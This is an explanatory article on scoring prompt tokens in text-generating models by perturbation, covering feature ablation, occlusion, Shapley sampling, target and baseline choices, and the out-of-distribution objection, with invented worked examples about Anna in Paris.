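# Scoring prompt tokens by perturbation in text-generating models: feature ablation, occlusion and Shapley value sampling

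## What it means to score the tokens of a prompt

Prompt attribution is a set of techniques for estimating how much each part of a prompt contributed to the text that a language model generated from it. Each part receives a score, which is positive if the part made the output more probable and negative if it made the output less probable. Researchers and developers use these scores to check which facts in a prompt an answer depends on, or to look for associations that a model has picked up in training. For example, in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) scored the parts of a prompt about the interests of a lawyer named Dave. The name "Dave" and the pronoun "His" both made golfing more probable and cooking less probable.

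One way to score the tokens of a prompt is to replace part of it with something neutral, run the model again and measure how much the probability of the original output changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing methods for explaining machine learning models rest on simulating the removal of parts of the input, an idea it traces to John Stuart Mill's method of difference. Three choices define each method in this family: how it removes part of the input, which behaviour of the model it explains, and how it summarises the influence of each part. Within this family, feature ablation and occlusion remove one piece or one window of text at a time, and Shapley value sampling adds pieces in many random orders.

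### How a language model generates text

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. In English most tokens match words fairly closely, while other languages are split more finely. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. A model's vocabulary, the full set of tokens available to it, usually contains on the order of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026).

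Given some text as context, the network computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. To generate text, the software picks a token from this distribution, either the most probable one or a random draw, and adds it to the end of the context. The model then computes a new distribution, and the process repeats. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the context is "So long and thanks for", and the next token is "all" with probability 0.44 or "the" with probability 0.33. If the software picks "all", the probability of "the" as the following token is 0.77. Models that work from left to right in this way, with their own output as part of their input, are called autoregressive.

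The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it. For "all the" that is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Products of many such factors soon become tiny, so it is easier to work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For a prompt x and an output of n tokens y₁ to yₙ:

log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

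*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) derives this formula from the chain rule of probability. The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. "All" contributes −0.82 nats and "the" −0.26, so the log-probability of "all the" is −1.08. The sum is a single number for an output of any length, and *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) divides it among the input tokens.

A log-probability is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when the model gives the token a probability of 1. A difference between two log-probabilities corresponds to a ratio between the probabilities, so a rise of 1 nat multiplies the probability by about 2.72, whatever its starting value. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) bases its score for a prompt token directly on such a ratio, the probability of the response with the token's information divided by the probability of the response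 without that information. A high log-probability means that a text is typical of what the model produces in that context, not that the text is true.

Scoring an existing text takes less computation than generating a new one because one forward pass (a single run through the network) returns the log-probabilities of all its tokens, as *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) notes. To measure how altering a prompt affects the probability of an earlier output, one can append that output to the altered prompt, run the model once and add up the log-probabilities of the output tokens. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts this way. It keeps the response fixed and changes only the prompt tokens under study, so the comparison does not take into account what the model would have written under the altered prompt.

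### A prompt with three features

A small example makes the remaining terms concrete. Take this prompt:

> Anna moved to Paris, near the Eiffel Tower, and took a French class. The country she lives in is

If the model continues with "France", "France" is the target, meaning the output text, or the part of it, whose probability the scores explain.

A feature is a piece of the prompt, such as a token, word, phrase or sentence, that a method replaces and scores as a unit. The baseline is what the method puts in a feature's place. The example has three features: "Paris" (feature 1), with the baseline "a city"; "the Eiffel Tower" (feature 2), with the baseline "a landmark"; and "French" (feature 3), with the baseline "cooking". The other words stay the same in every version of the prompt and receive no score, although the model uses them. Without "The country she lives in is", there would be little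 reason to expect the name of a country.

The value function v(S) is the number the model gives for the target when only the features in the set S are present and the rest are at baseline. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) defines it this way for neural networks in general. In the example, v(S) is the log-probability of "France" in nats. An evaluation is one computation of v for one perturbed prompt. Each feature is either present or absent, so three features allow 2³ = 8 sets, each with its own version of the prompt. The table omits the prompt's second sentence, which is the same in all eight versions.

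| Features present | First sentence of the prompt | v(S), nats | Probability of "France" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Anna moved to a city, near a landmark, and took a cooking class. | −6.0 | 0.25% |
| {1} | Anna moved to Paris, near a landmark, and took a cooking class. | −2.0 | 13.5% |
| {2} | Anna moved to a city, near the Eiffel Tower, and took a cooking class. | −2.0 | 13.5% |
| {3} | Anna moved to a city, near a landmark, and took a French class. | −5.0 | 0.67% |
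| {1,2} | Anna moved to Paris, near the Eiffel Tower, and took a cooking class. | −1.8 | 16.5% |
| {1,3} | Anna moved to Paris, near a landmark, and took a French class. | −1.0 | 36.8% |
| {2,3} | Anna moved to a city, near the Eiffel Tower, and took a French class. | −1.0 | 36.8% |
| {1,2,3} | Anna moved to Paris, near the Eiffel Tower, and took a French class. | −0.8 | 44.9% |

These numbers are invented. No model produced them, and their only purpose is to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

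A feature's marginal contribution is the change in v when it joins a set S of other features, or v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) for feature i. Adding "Paris" to the prompt with no features raises v from −6.0 to −2.0, a marginal contribution of 4.0 nats. Adding it to the prompt that already has "the Eiffel Tower" raises v from −2.0 to −1.8, a contribution of only 0.2 nats. The same word, with the same baseline, has an effect twenty times larger when "the Eiffel Tower" is absent.

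Features interact when the effect of one depends on which others are present. "Paris" and "the Eiffel Tower" interact because they are redundant. Both indicate that Anna is in the French capital, so removing only one changes little. "French" interacts with neither, since it raises v by the same amount whichever of them are present. This is true only on the logarithmic scale. Adding "French" raises the probability of "France" from 0.25% to 0.67% when neither place is named, and from 16.5% to 44.9% when both are. The probability grows by the same factor in both cases, but the gain in percentage points is far larger in the second.

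An attribution score is the number a method assigns to one feature for one target. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet, 2024) gives the example of a model that has to predict a verb whose subject is "keys", with the noun "cabinet" between the two. "Keys" gets a positive score for the verb and "cabinet" gets a negative one.

In the example, each feature has four marginal contributions, one for each combination of the other two features, and the method has to reduce them to a single score. The four are equal for "French" but differ for "Paris", where a method must select one or average them by some rule. Jumelet and Zuidema object to attribution scores in general because such scores lump interactions together, so a reader cannot tell whether a large score comes from the feature alone or from its combination with its neighbours. A table of all eight values, one for each set of features,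 would avoid the problem, but the number of sets doubles with each added feature, and a prompt with 20 features has more than a million.

### Perturbation and gradient methods

Perturbation methods change the input and run the model again. Gradient methods instead differentiate the output to calculate how fast the target's log-probability (or another output number) would change if a token's embedding, the vector that represents it inside the network, moved by a very small amount. Covert and colleagues describe such gradients as infinitesimal perturbations. Swapping "Paris" for "a city" is a large change, and Liang and colleagues point out that the gradient at the original input gives only a first-order approximation to the effect of a change of that size. Gradient methods also require the weights, the trained numbers inside the network, because the derivative has to pass back through its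 layers. Perturbation methods require only outputs, as Miglani and colleagues note, so they can treat the model as a black box. The outputs must include log-probabilities, which anyone running an open-weight model can read but which some companies withhold. An undated blog post, *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, lists GPT-5 and Claude among the models that return no log-probabilities, and GPT-4 and Gemini among those that return them only for the most probable tokens.

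### From a list of scores to a matrix

Attribution methods came into wide use on classifiers, which choose one label from a limited set. A classifier makes one prediction per input, so each feature gets one score. A language model can also be used as a classifier. In an earlier draft of their book, Jurafsky and Martin have a model classify the sentence "I like Jackie Chan" by asking for its sentiment and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. The prompt about Anna also requires only one prediction if "France" is a single token, so its three features get three scores.

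When the output has several tokens, each can have its own list of scores, because each comes from its own distribution and has its own log-probability. Together the lists form an attribution matrix, a table with the score of every input feature for every output token. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* gives the example of the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which has 8 tokens, so an answer of 6 tokens gives 8 × 6 = 48 scores. Separate scores can show large effects that cancel out in a total. In the experiment with Dave the lawyer, his home city of Palm Coast scored 1.08 for golfing, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. The sum is about −0.07, which would suggest that the city hardly mattered.

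The matrix also gains rows as the output gets longer, because output tokens become inputs. In the formula for the log-probability, each output token depends on the prompt and on all the output tokens before it. A full account of a late token therefore has to include the earlier output tokens as possible causes. *Noiser* (2025) scores every preceding token without separating prompt tokens from output tokens. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), which presents a Python library for attribution in text generation, puts the two kinds in separate blocks. In one of its examples, a model translates the English sentence "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch as "De leraar verliest zijn baan", where *leraar* is a male teacher and *zijn* means "his". The table shows the scores for the three middle words of the Dutch sentence.

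| | leraar | verliest | zijn |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English input** | | | |
| The | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| teacher | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| loses | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| her | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| job | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| **Earlier Dutch output** | | | |
| De | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| leraar | | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| verliest | | | 0.18 |

The scores come from a gradient method, but a perturbation method would produce a table of the same shape. The lower block is a triangle because a token can only influence the tokens after it. For an input of m tokens and an output of n, the two blocks hold m × n + n(n − 1)/2 scores. The Krusty Krab example would have 63 scores instead of 48 if it included both blocks.

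The column for *zijn* shows why the lower block is useful. The model translated "her" as "his", and the English word "teacher" has a score of only 0.03 for that mistake. *Leraar*, the masculine noun that the model had produced two words earlier, has 0.13. "Teacher" has a score of 0.20 for *leraar*, so part of its influence on the pronoun may have passed through the Dutch noun. The upper block alone could make the occupation seem almost irrelevant to the wrong pronoun, because it leaves out the score of *leraar* for *zijn*. Likewise, a perturbation method that replaces "teacher" but keeps *leraar* in place measures only the English word's direct influence on *zijn*, not any influence that passed through the earlier output.

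## Choosing which part of the output to explain

Each attribution score explains one target, so choosing the target comes before choosing the method. The score depends on the output text, how much of it is scored and the scale of measurement.

### The model's own output or a supplied text

The usual target is the text the model produced from the full prompt. If the user names no target, the Captum library described by Miglani and colleagues scores the most likely output. The user can also supply text the model never wrote, such as the correct answer to a question it got wrong. The Inseq library then skips generation and feeds the supplied tokens to the model one at a time. Sarti and colleagues recommend this for comparing nearly identical sentences and for finding what in the input supports a desired output. They caution that it has limits when the supplied text is very different from what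 the model would naturally produce.

In both cases the target stays the same while the prompt changes, so the scores explain only what made the target likely. In the example about Anna, replacing both "Paris" and "the Eiffel Tower" leaves "France" with a probability of 0.67%. The remaining 99.33% goes to other tokens, but the scores don't show which ones.

An experiment by Miglani and colleagues has the same limit. They asked a model whether a favourable film review was positive or negative, put four labelled example reviews in the prompt, and scored each example for the answer "Positive". All four Shapley values were negative, and the lowest (−0.28) was for an example labelled positive. The examples therefore made "Positive" less likely, but the lost probability could have gone to "Negative" or to a reply in some other form. Scoring "Negative" as a second target or generating new answers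 could show which.

### One score per token or one for the whole text

With log-probability as the scale, the score for a whole text is the sum of the scores for its tokens. Let vⱼ(S) be the log-probability of the j-th output token, given the perturbed prompt and the output tokens before it. By the chain rule, v(S) = v₁(S) + … + vₙ(S). Feature ablation gives feature i the score v(all) − v(all without i), which splits into one difference per token:

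v(all) − v(all without i) = [v₁(all) − v₁(all without i)] + … + [vₙ(all) − vₙ(all without i)]

The Shapley value of a feature is a weighted average of its marginal contributions. The weights depend on how many features are present, not on v, so they are the same for every output token. Each marginal contribution splits by token as above, so the weighted average does too. This also holds for estimates from randomly sampled orders, as long as the same orders are used for every output token. Both methods are linear in v, so adding two value functions adds their scores.

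The token log-probabilities all come from the same forward pass, so the full table of token scores needs no more evaluations than the total alone. Keeping the token scores therefore makes sense, since they can be added up later over the whole text or a phrase of interest. A total can hide opposite effects, as it did for Palm Coast in the example of Dave the lawyer. It also includes commas and function words, which may not be of interest.

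Losses in raw probability don't add up in this way because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose the output has two tokens, and removing a feature lowers the probability of the first from 0.5 to 0.25 and of the second from 0.8 to 0.4. The two losses, 0.25 and 0.40, sum to 0.65, but the probability of the whole text falls by only 0.30, from 0.40 to 0.10. On the logarithmic scale, each token loses 0.693 nats and the text loses 1.386, which is the sum of the two.

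### Logit, probability, log-probability or entropy

The scale also affects the relative sizes of the features' scores. The table shows what happens to "France" when feature ablation replaces one feature of the example prompt with its baseline.

| Feature replaced | Log-probability, nats | Loss, nats | Probability | Loss in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.8 | | 0.449 | |
| "Paris" | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.368 | 0.081 |
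| "the Eiffel Tower" | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.368 | 0.081 |
| "French" | −1.8 | 1.0 | 0.165 | 0.284 |

"French" scores five times as high as "Paris" in nats but only 3.5 times as high in probability. Ablation always ranks tokens in the same order on both scales, because every score is a change from the full prompt's value and a lower log-probability always means a lower probability. Shapley values average changes from different starting points, and in this example their ranking reverses between the two scales.

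Probability is the easier scale to interpret, since a loss of 0.284 means the model would produce "France" about 28 fewer times in 100 draws. However, it is of little use for long or unlikely texts, whose probabilities are close to zero with or without any given feature. Log-probability still shows differences for these texts, though some may not matter in practice. A rise from one in a billion to one in a million adds 6.9 nats, yet the model would almost never produce the text in either case.

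A logit is harder to interpret because it has no fixed zero point. Adding 5 to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a feature that did this would get a score of 5 without changing the model's behaviour. The difference between two logits doesn't have this problem, since it equals the difference between the two log-probabilities.

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. It is the sum of −p log p over the vocabulary, and it is zero when one token has all the probability. Miglani and colleagues mention it as an example of a custom target in Captum. When entropy is the target, a positive score means that the feature made the model less certain. Entropy doesn't depend on which token is likely, so a feature can completely change the model's answer and still score zero. This would happen if the feature changed the probabilities from 90% for "France" and 10% for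 "Spain" to the reverse.

### Why this token and not another

A token's probability depends on many things, including grammar, topic and tone. Yin and Neubig argue in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) that a single set of scores mixes the evidence for all of them. Their example is a model that continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Standard methods often give the highest score to the last word, "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing". That score doesn't explain why the model preferred "barking" to "crying", which fits the grammar equally well.

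Their solution is to explain the target in contrast to a foil, a token that the model could have produced instead. In their gradient-based scores for the example, "dog" favours "barking" over "crying", and "stop" favours "barking" over "walking". The perturbation version, contrastive input erasure, subtracts the foil's ablation score from the target's:

contrastive score = [q(target | full input) − q(target | input without i)] − [q(foil | full input) − q(foil | input without i)]

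The method is feature ablation with v equal to q(target) − q(foil), where q is the model's output for a token. It removes token i by setting it to zero. Because Shapley values are linear in v, the Shapley values for this difference are the target's values minus the foil's. One forward pass gives the probabilities of both tokens, so adding a foil requires no extra runs.

In the example about Anna, "Belgium" could be the foil for "France". Suppose that replacing "French" with "cooking" lowers the log-probability of "Belgium" from −4.0 to −4.9 (these numbers are also invented). "French" then has a score of 1.0 for "France" and 0.9 for "Belgium", so its contrastive score is 0.1. The word suggests a French-speaking country but barely favors France over Belgium.

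Yin and Neubig tested the idea on pairs of English sentences that differ in one word, only one of which is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, the decisive word is "teenagers", which rules out "herself". They scored each method by the mean reciprocal rank of the decisive word, which is 1 if that word always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Across the 11 grammatical patterns in their full results, contrastive erasure averages 0.65 on GPT-2 and 0.73 on GPT-Neo, a similar model. Ordinary erasure averages 0.60 and 0.61, and random scores average 0.57 on both.

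Contrastive erasure did better than ordinary erasure on nine of the 11 patterns for each model, but on GPT-2 it did worse than random scores on four patterns. In all four, the decisive word comes almost immediately before the target. Yin and Neubig found that for most methods the contrastive version helped more when the evidence was further from the target.

They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. The students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 63.1% with ordinary erasure and 64.6% with contrastive erasure. The students called the explanation useful in 46.5% of cases for ordinary erasure and 64.9% for contrastive erasure. The effect on perceived usefulness was much larger than the effect on accuracy. The accuracy effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.05) in an analysis that pooled erasure with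 a gradient method.

Others soon took up the method. Sarti and colleagues included a contrastive target in Inseq, and *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) compared its own contrastive methods with contrastive erasure. The benefit seems to depend on the task. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) compared contrastive and ordinary explanations on four text-classification datasets, without using perturbation methods. The two kinds largely agreed, and they matched the reasons people gave equally well. This suggests that a foil adds little when there are only a few classes, which is consistent with Yin and Neubig's argument about the very large number of possible next tokens.

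A suitable foil can be hard to find in practice. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, collected 926 failures of small open-weight models on four benchmarks and looked for the first wrong token in each. They accepted a foil only if replacing the wrong token with it led the model to a correct answer and the two logits differed by more than 1. They found a suitable pair for 40.7% of the failures in mathematics, 17.0% of those in long agentic tasks, and about a fifth overall, though a looser rule would have admitted more. They calculated the scores by propagating the logit difference back through the network, but a perturbation method would need the same pairs of tokens.

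### Models that return only text

Some commercial models return no log-probabilities, so v has to be computed from the generated text. One approach is to generate a new response to each perturbed prompt and measure its similarity to the original response. These scores reflect what the model writes when a feature is missing, unlike the probability of a fixed text.

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) uses this approach. The method generates a response to the prompt with each token removed in turn, and to a random sample of other token combinations. It represents every response as a list of word weights in which rarer words count for more (TF-IDF), and v is the cosine similarity between this list and the one for the original response. A token's score is the average similarity over the combinations that include it minus the average over those that don't.

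Despite the name, this difference is not in general a Shapley value. If the sample covered all eight combinations of three features, each of a feature's four marginal contributions would have a weight of 1/4. The Shapley formula gives a weight of 1/3 each to the contributions with no other feature or both others present, and 1/6 each to the two with one other feature present. If the sample contains only the combinations with one token removed, the method ranks the tokens in the same order as feature ablation.

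To test TokenSHAP, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts and checked whether these words scored lower than the original ones. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP and 0.019 for scores obtained by asking a language model. Randomly assigned scores, which do not depend on the words, still produced a gap of 0.017, so about half of TokenSHAP's gap could be an artefact of the test.

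Text-based scores contain noise that log-probabilities avoid. The first source is sampling, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose a model answers the question about Anna with one randomly drawn word, and v is 1 if the word is "France" and 0 otherwise. Removing "Paris" changes the probability of "France" by 0.081, and it would take about 290 draws from each of the two prompts for that difference to be twice its standard error. For "French", about 20 draws from each would be enough. With log-probabilities, one forward pass per prompt gives the exact values. Always choosing the most probable word would remove the randomness, but "Paris" would score zero if "France" remained the most probable word without it.

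The second source is the similarity measure. Two responses can have the same meaning in different words. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". A measure based on shared words treats these as partly different. It would also treat "She lives in France" and "She lives in Spain" as very similar, although the answer has changed.

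Rauba and colleagues deal with the first problem by comparing groups of responses. Their method replaces a word with a near-synonym, draws many responses to both prompts (40 each in their sample code) and turns each response into an embedding that represents its meaning. The score is the energy distance, which is twice the average distance between the two groups minus the average distance within each group. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, they shuffle the responses between the groups hundreds of times and count how often the distance is at least as large as the original. In their medical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect. The score measures sensitivity to small changes of wording, rather than the effect of removing a word's information. It also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a word made the original response more or less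 likely.

The same paper claims that, "to the best of our knowledge", Shapley values have no well-founded theory for language models, especially for open-ended text. This is too broad, because Shapley's theorem requires only that each set of features has one fixed value. The log-probability of a fixed text meets this condition, however long or open-ended the text is.

The condition can fail for newly generated text. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) proves that Shapley's properties hold if the software generates one response per set of features, stores it and reuses it throughout. If it draws a new response each time, the scores are no longer guaranteed to satisfy efficiency, the property that they sum to v(all features) minus v(no features). The values of the intermediate sets normally cancel out in this sum, but two random draws for the same set usually differ and leave a remainder.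 Averaging several draws makes the remainder smaller but may not eliminate it. Storing the responses restores efficiency but makes the model seem less random than it is in actual use.

*Shapley in Context* (2026) contains further proofs for models that output a measure of financial risk, but that output is a single number, not free text. The theory doesn't determine which similarity measure to use for free text. Shapley values divide up whatever v measures, so any faults in the measure also affect them.

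### When to score the generated prefix

The output tokens that come before a given token form its generated prefix. Sarti and colleagues recommend scoring the prefix along with the prompt in most cases. They give the example of a model that answers a question with "yes" and then stops. It may stop mainly because "yes" is already there, and scores for the prompt alone would not show this.

The prefix also matters for grammar and style. In one translation that Yin and Neubig examined, a model has to choose between the French pronouns *il* and *elle* for "it", which refers to a vase. Contrastive scores from a gradient method show that the model relied on *nouveau vase* ("new vase") in its own French text, where the adjective is masculine. In another translation, the polite *vous* earlier in the output favoured the polite *votre* over the familiar *ton* for "your".

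Scoring the prefix can also show whether a model is following its instructions or just continuing its own text. Tan and colleagues divided the input into the instruction, the rest of the request and the answer so far, and compared three sizes of the same model on errors made by the smallest. In the larger models, all three parts gave less support to the wrong token. Tan and colleagues suggest that these models rely more on the task and are less likely to just continue what they have written.

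Leaving the prefix out makes sense when the question is only about the prompt, for example which source word corresponds to which word of a translation. It also makes sense for a score for the whole output. If "teacher" made the Dutch noun *leraar* more likely, the total already includes that effect in the term for *leraar*.

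## Choosing the input pieces and what replaces them

Once the target is fixed, the next steps are to divide the prompt into features and give each one a baseline. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation*, Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) describe Shapley values as a perturbation method whose only setting is the baseline, though for text the division into features is also a setting.

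### Tokens, phrases and passages

A feature can be as small as a token or as large as a retrieved document. The prompt about Anna works like a template with three slots. It often makes sense to leave the rest of a prompt unscored. When Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared explanation methods in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, several of their datasets paired a question with a document. They never replaced words in the question, because the question tells the model what to do with the document. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains how uncertain a language model is about its answers, scores only tokens that contain a letter or digit, and skips punctuation and formatting labels.

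Single tokens are the simplest features but often aren't meaningful units. In an example from Miglani and colleagues, replacing only "Palm" in "Palm Coast" produces the name of a city that doesn't exist in Florida, and the model may react to the strange name as well as to the loss of the real one. Tokenizers also split some words. One splits "spending" into "sp" and "ending", and replacing "sp" leaves a word with a different meaning. Treating the whole name or word as one feature avoids both problems.

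Replacing individual characters can also change how the tokenizer splits the text. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) describes this problem in DNA models, where a common test replaces the letters of a sequence one after another with N. HyenaDNA reads single letters, so its number of tokens stays the same. DNABERT-2 uses longer tokens, which the Ns break up, so replacing 20 to 50 letters expands its input by a factor of 1.28 to 1.67. The measured drop then combines the effect of the lost evidence with that of the new segmentation. The same could happen in English if a method replaced part of a word with a row of symbols.

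Pieces that have to agree can be grouped and replaced together. In the prompt about Dave the lawyer, replacing "Palm Coast" with "Seattle" but keeping "FL" puts Seattle in Florida, and replacing "Dave" with "Sarah" but keeping "His" gives Sarah the wrong pronoun. Miglani and colleagues suggest treating the city and state as one feature, and the name and pronoun as another. Each group then gets a single score, which doesn't show which member mattered. Measuring the effects of the name and the pronoun separately requires keeping them as separate features and accepting some mismatched sentences.

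Sometimes the information of interest is spread over several parts of the text. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) therefore uses whole concepts as features, such as a patient's mental status on arrival at hospital, and has a second language model rewrite the text to change one concept. The paper compares the effect of each change with the reasons the tested model gives for its answer. On one medical question, mental status had a relatively large effect on the answers of both models tested, but they frequently left it out of their explanations.

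For long prompts, sentences or passages are more practical. ContextCite, a method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024), scores each sentence of the source text. According to *TokenShapley* (2025), it is mainly suited to sentences because scoring individual tokens takes a lot of computation. A text usually remains grammatical when a whole sentence is removed, although a later "she" or "this" may no longer refer to anything. But a sentence may contain several facts, and its score doesn't show which of them the model used.

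### What the model receives in place of a missing piece

Most models can't ignore part of their input, so perturbation methods have to simulate removing it. Covert and colleagues set two conditions for a proper simulation. When all features are present, the result must equal the model's normal output. When only a subset S of the features is present, the result must not depend on the original values of the missing features. Blurring part of an image fails the second condition because large objects such as mountains remain visible.

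The table shows what a model would receive if each of the common text replacements were applied to "Paris".

| Replacement | Start of the prompt as the model receives it |
|---|---|
| Deletion | Anna moved to, near the Eiffel Tower |
| Attention masking | The original sentence, with "Paris" hidden from the other tokens |
| Padding, mask or unknown token | Anna moved to (special token), near the Eiffel Tower |
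| Zero embedding | Anna moved to (vector of zeros), near the Eiffel Tower |
| Token number 0 in GPT-2 | Anna moved to!, near the Eiffel Tower |
| Alternative of the same kind | Anna moved to Rome, near the Eiffel Tower |
| Sampled alternatives | Several versions, each with a different city |

Deleting a piece of the prompt shifts every later token to an earlier position and can leave a broken sentence with no sign that anything is missing. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* notes that many implementations insert a baseline token instead, to keep the length or the tokenization stable. Substituting a natural phrase can also change the length. For example, replacing "Paris" with "a city" probably adds one token, which shifts the tokens after it one position later.

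Attention masking leaves the text unchanged but blocks the connections through which other tokens receive information from the hidden one. If the block applies in every layer and to every later token, nothing about "Paris" can reach the output. The later tokens also keep their positions if the software still counts the hidden token. A variant that needs less computation blocks only the connection to the token the model is about to produce. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses this variant to measure how one step of a model's written reasoning affects a later step. It describes the result as an approximation, because the steps in between still carry information from the removed one. In the prompt about Anna, the internal vectors for "country" may already contain information about "Paris", so this variant doesn't meet Covert and colleagues' second condition.

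Replacing a token with a special token keeps the prompt the same length, but a text-generating model may have had little training on special tokens. Padding tokens fill short texts up to a common length, and the software normally hides them from the model. A mask token marks a blank for the model to fill in. Models such as BERT and RoBERTa are trained on this task, but most text-generating models don't have a mask token. An unknown token stands for text that the vocabulary can't represent, so it rarely occurs with a tokenizer that can encode any text.

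Replacing a token with a beginning-of-text or end-of-text marker carries a different risk. Models can give these markers a lot of attention regardless of the text, which makes them "attention sinks". *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) therefore uses padding tokens as replacements, but in the Qwen models it tests, the padding token is also the end-of-text marker.

A zero embedding replaces the token's vector with zeros. XU-RS does this, keeping the input the same length and leaving the position visible to the model. The network still processes the zero vector as an input rather than as missing information, and probably no real token produces that vector. Ancona and colleagues point out that setting a feature to zero also defines a baseline, even if nobody chose it as one.

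Token number 0 is easy to confuse with a zero embedding. It is the first entry in a model's vocabulary, and it differs between models. In BERT it is the padding token and in Llama 2 the unknown token, but in GPT-2 and Llama 3 it is an exclamation mark. If software replaces "Paris" in a GPT-2 prompt with token 0, the score measures the effect of replacing "Paris" with an exclamation mark. Decoding token 0 with the model's own tokenizer shows whether this is a problem.

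### "Paris" against "a city" and "Paris" against "Rome"

Miglani and colleagues recommend a baseline that fits the context, to keep the prompt natural. In the prompt about Dave, they replace "Palm Coast" with "Seattle" and "lawyer" with "doctor". The text stays coherent, but the replacements change the information the model receives rather than remove it.

An attribution score always compares a feature with its baseline. In the prompt about Anna, "Paris" has an ablation score of 0.2 nats against "a city". If replacing "Paris" with "Rome" instead lowered the log-probability of "France" from −0.8 to −2.3 (another invented number), the score would be 1.5 nats.

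Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. The comparison with "a city" shows how much the name adds if the model already knows that Anna moved to some city. The comparison with "Rome" shows how much it matters that she moved to Paris rather than Rome. The larger score includes the evidence that "Rome" gives for Italy, and perhaps also the model's response to an Eiffel Tower in Rome, so a score of 1.5 doesn't mean that "Paris" alone contributed 1.5 nats.

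Averaging over several alternatives makes the result less dependent on any one of them. Captum accepts a list of baselines or a function that draws them at random, so "Dave" can be compared with a range of common first names, not just "Sarah". The average still depends on which alternatives are in the list, and it can hide large differences between them. Suppose "France" has a log-probability of −0.7 when "Lyon" replaces "Paris". "Paris" scores 1.5 against "Rome" and −0.1 against "Lyon", with an average of 0.7. Averaging the two probabilities before taking the logarithm gives a score of only about 0.4.

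The alternatives can come from several distributions. In their survey, Covert and colleagues distinguish marginal sampling, which draws replacements without regard to the features still present, from conditional sampling, which draws replacements that fit those features. Marginal sampling might put Anna in Tokyo, near the Eiffel Tower, while conditional sampling would usually restore Paris, since the tower is there.

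Covert and colleagues argue for the conditional version:

v(S) = the average output of the model over all inputs that contain the features in S, weighted by how likely each input is

Averaging over the missing features using their conditional distribution given the remaining features has been shown to be the only way of averaging that is consistent with the standard rules of probability. It also allows scores to be interpreted as measures of the information in the features. In practice the conditional distribution is hard to compute, so existing methods only approximate it.

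Conditional sampling can also give a token credit for a connection the model hasn't learned. Suppose the model doesn't associate the Eiffel Tower with Paris. If "Paris" is removed from the prompt and "the Eiffel Tower" is kept, the sampling procedure would still fill in "Paris", and the probability of "France" would rise. "The Eiffel Tower" would get credit for that rise, even though the connection to Paris came from the sampling procedure. Conditional sampling is therefore better for measuring what information the text contains, while a fixed baseline or marginal sampling is better for measuring how the model responds to the words it receives. Covert and colleagues note that others have argued for marginal sampling, which is also the default in SHAP, a widely used program for estimating Shapley values.

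### The out-of-distribution objection

Many perturbed prompts are out-of-distribution, meaning they are unlike the text the model was trained on. The main objection to perturbation methods is that a drop in probability may come from this mismatch rather than from the lost information. If deleting the city from a prompt leaves "Anna moved to, near the Eiffel Tower" and makes "France" less likely, the missing city and the broken grammar could each be a cause.

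Damaging the input can also fail to lower the model's confidence where one would expect a drop. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* with a procedure called input reduction. It removes the least important word from an input, recalculates the importance of the remaining words and repeats this for as long as the model gives the same answer. One of their models read a passage about Nikola Tesla and answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Shortening the question to the single word "did" left the answer unchanged and raised the model's confidence from 0.78 to 0.91.

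Feng and colleagues tested three models, each on a different task. The average reduced input had 2.27 words for questions about a text, 2.30 for questions about an image and 1.50 for judging whether one sentence follows from another. People needed more words than the models did. On the questions about a text, crowd workers scored 80.58 out of 100 with the full question and 31.72 with the reduced one. When shown a reduced question next to one shortened at random, they preferred the reduced one only 53.70% of the time.

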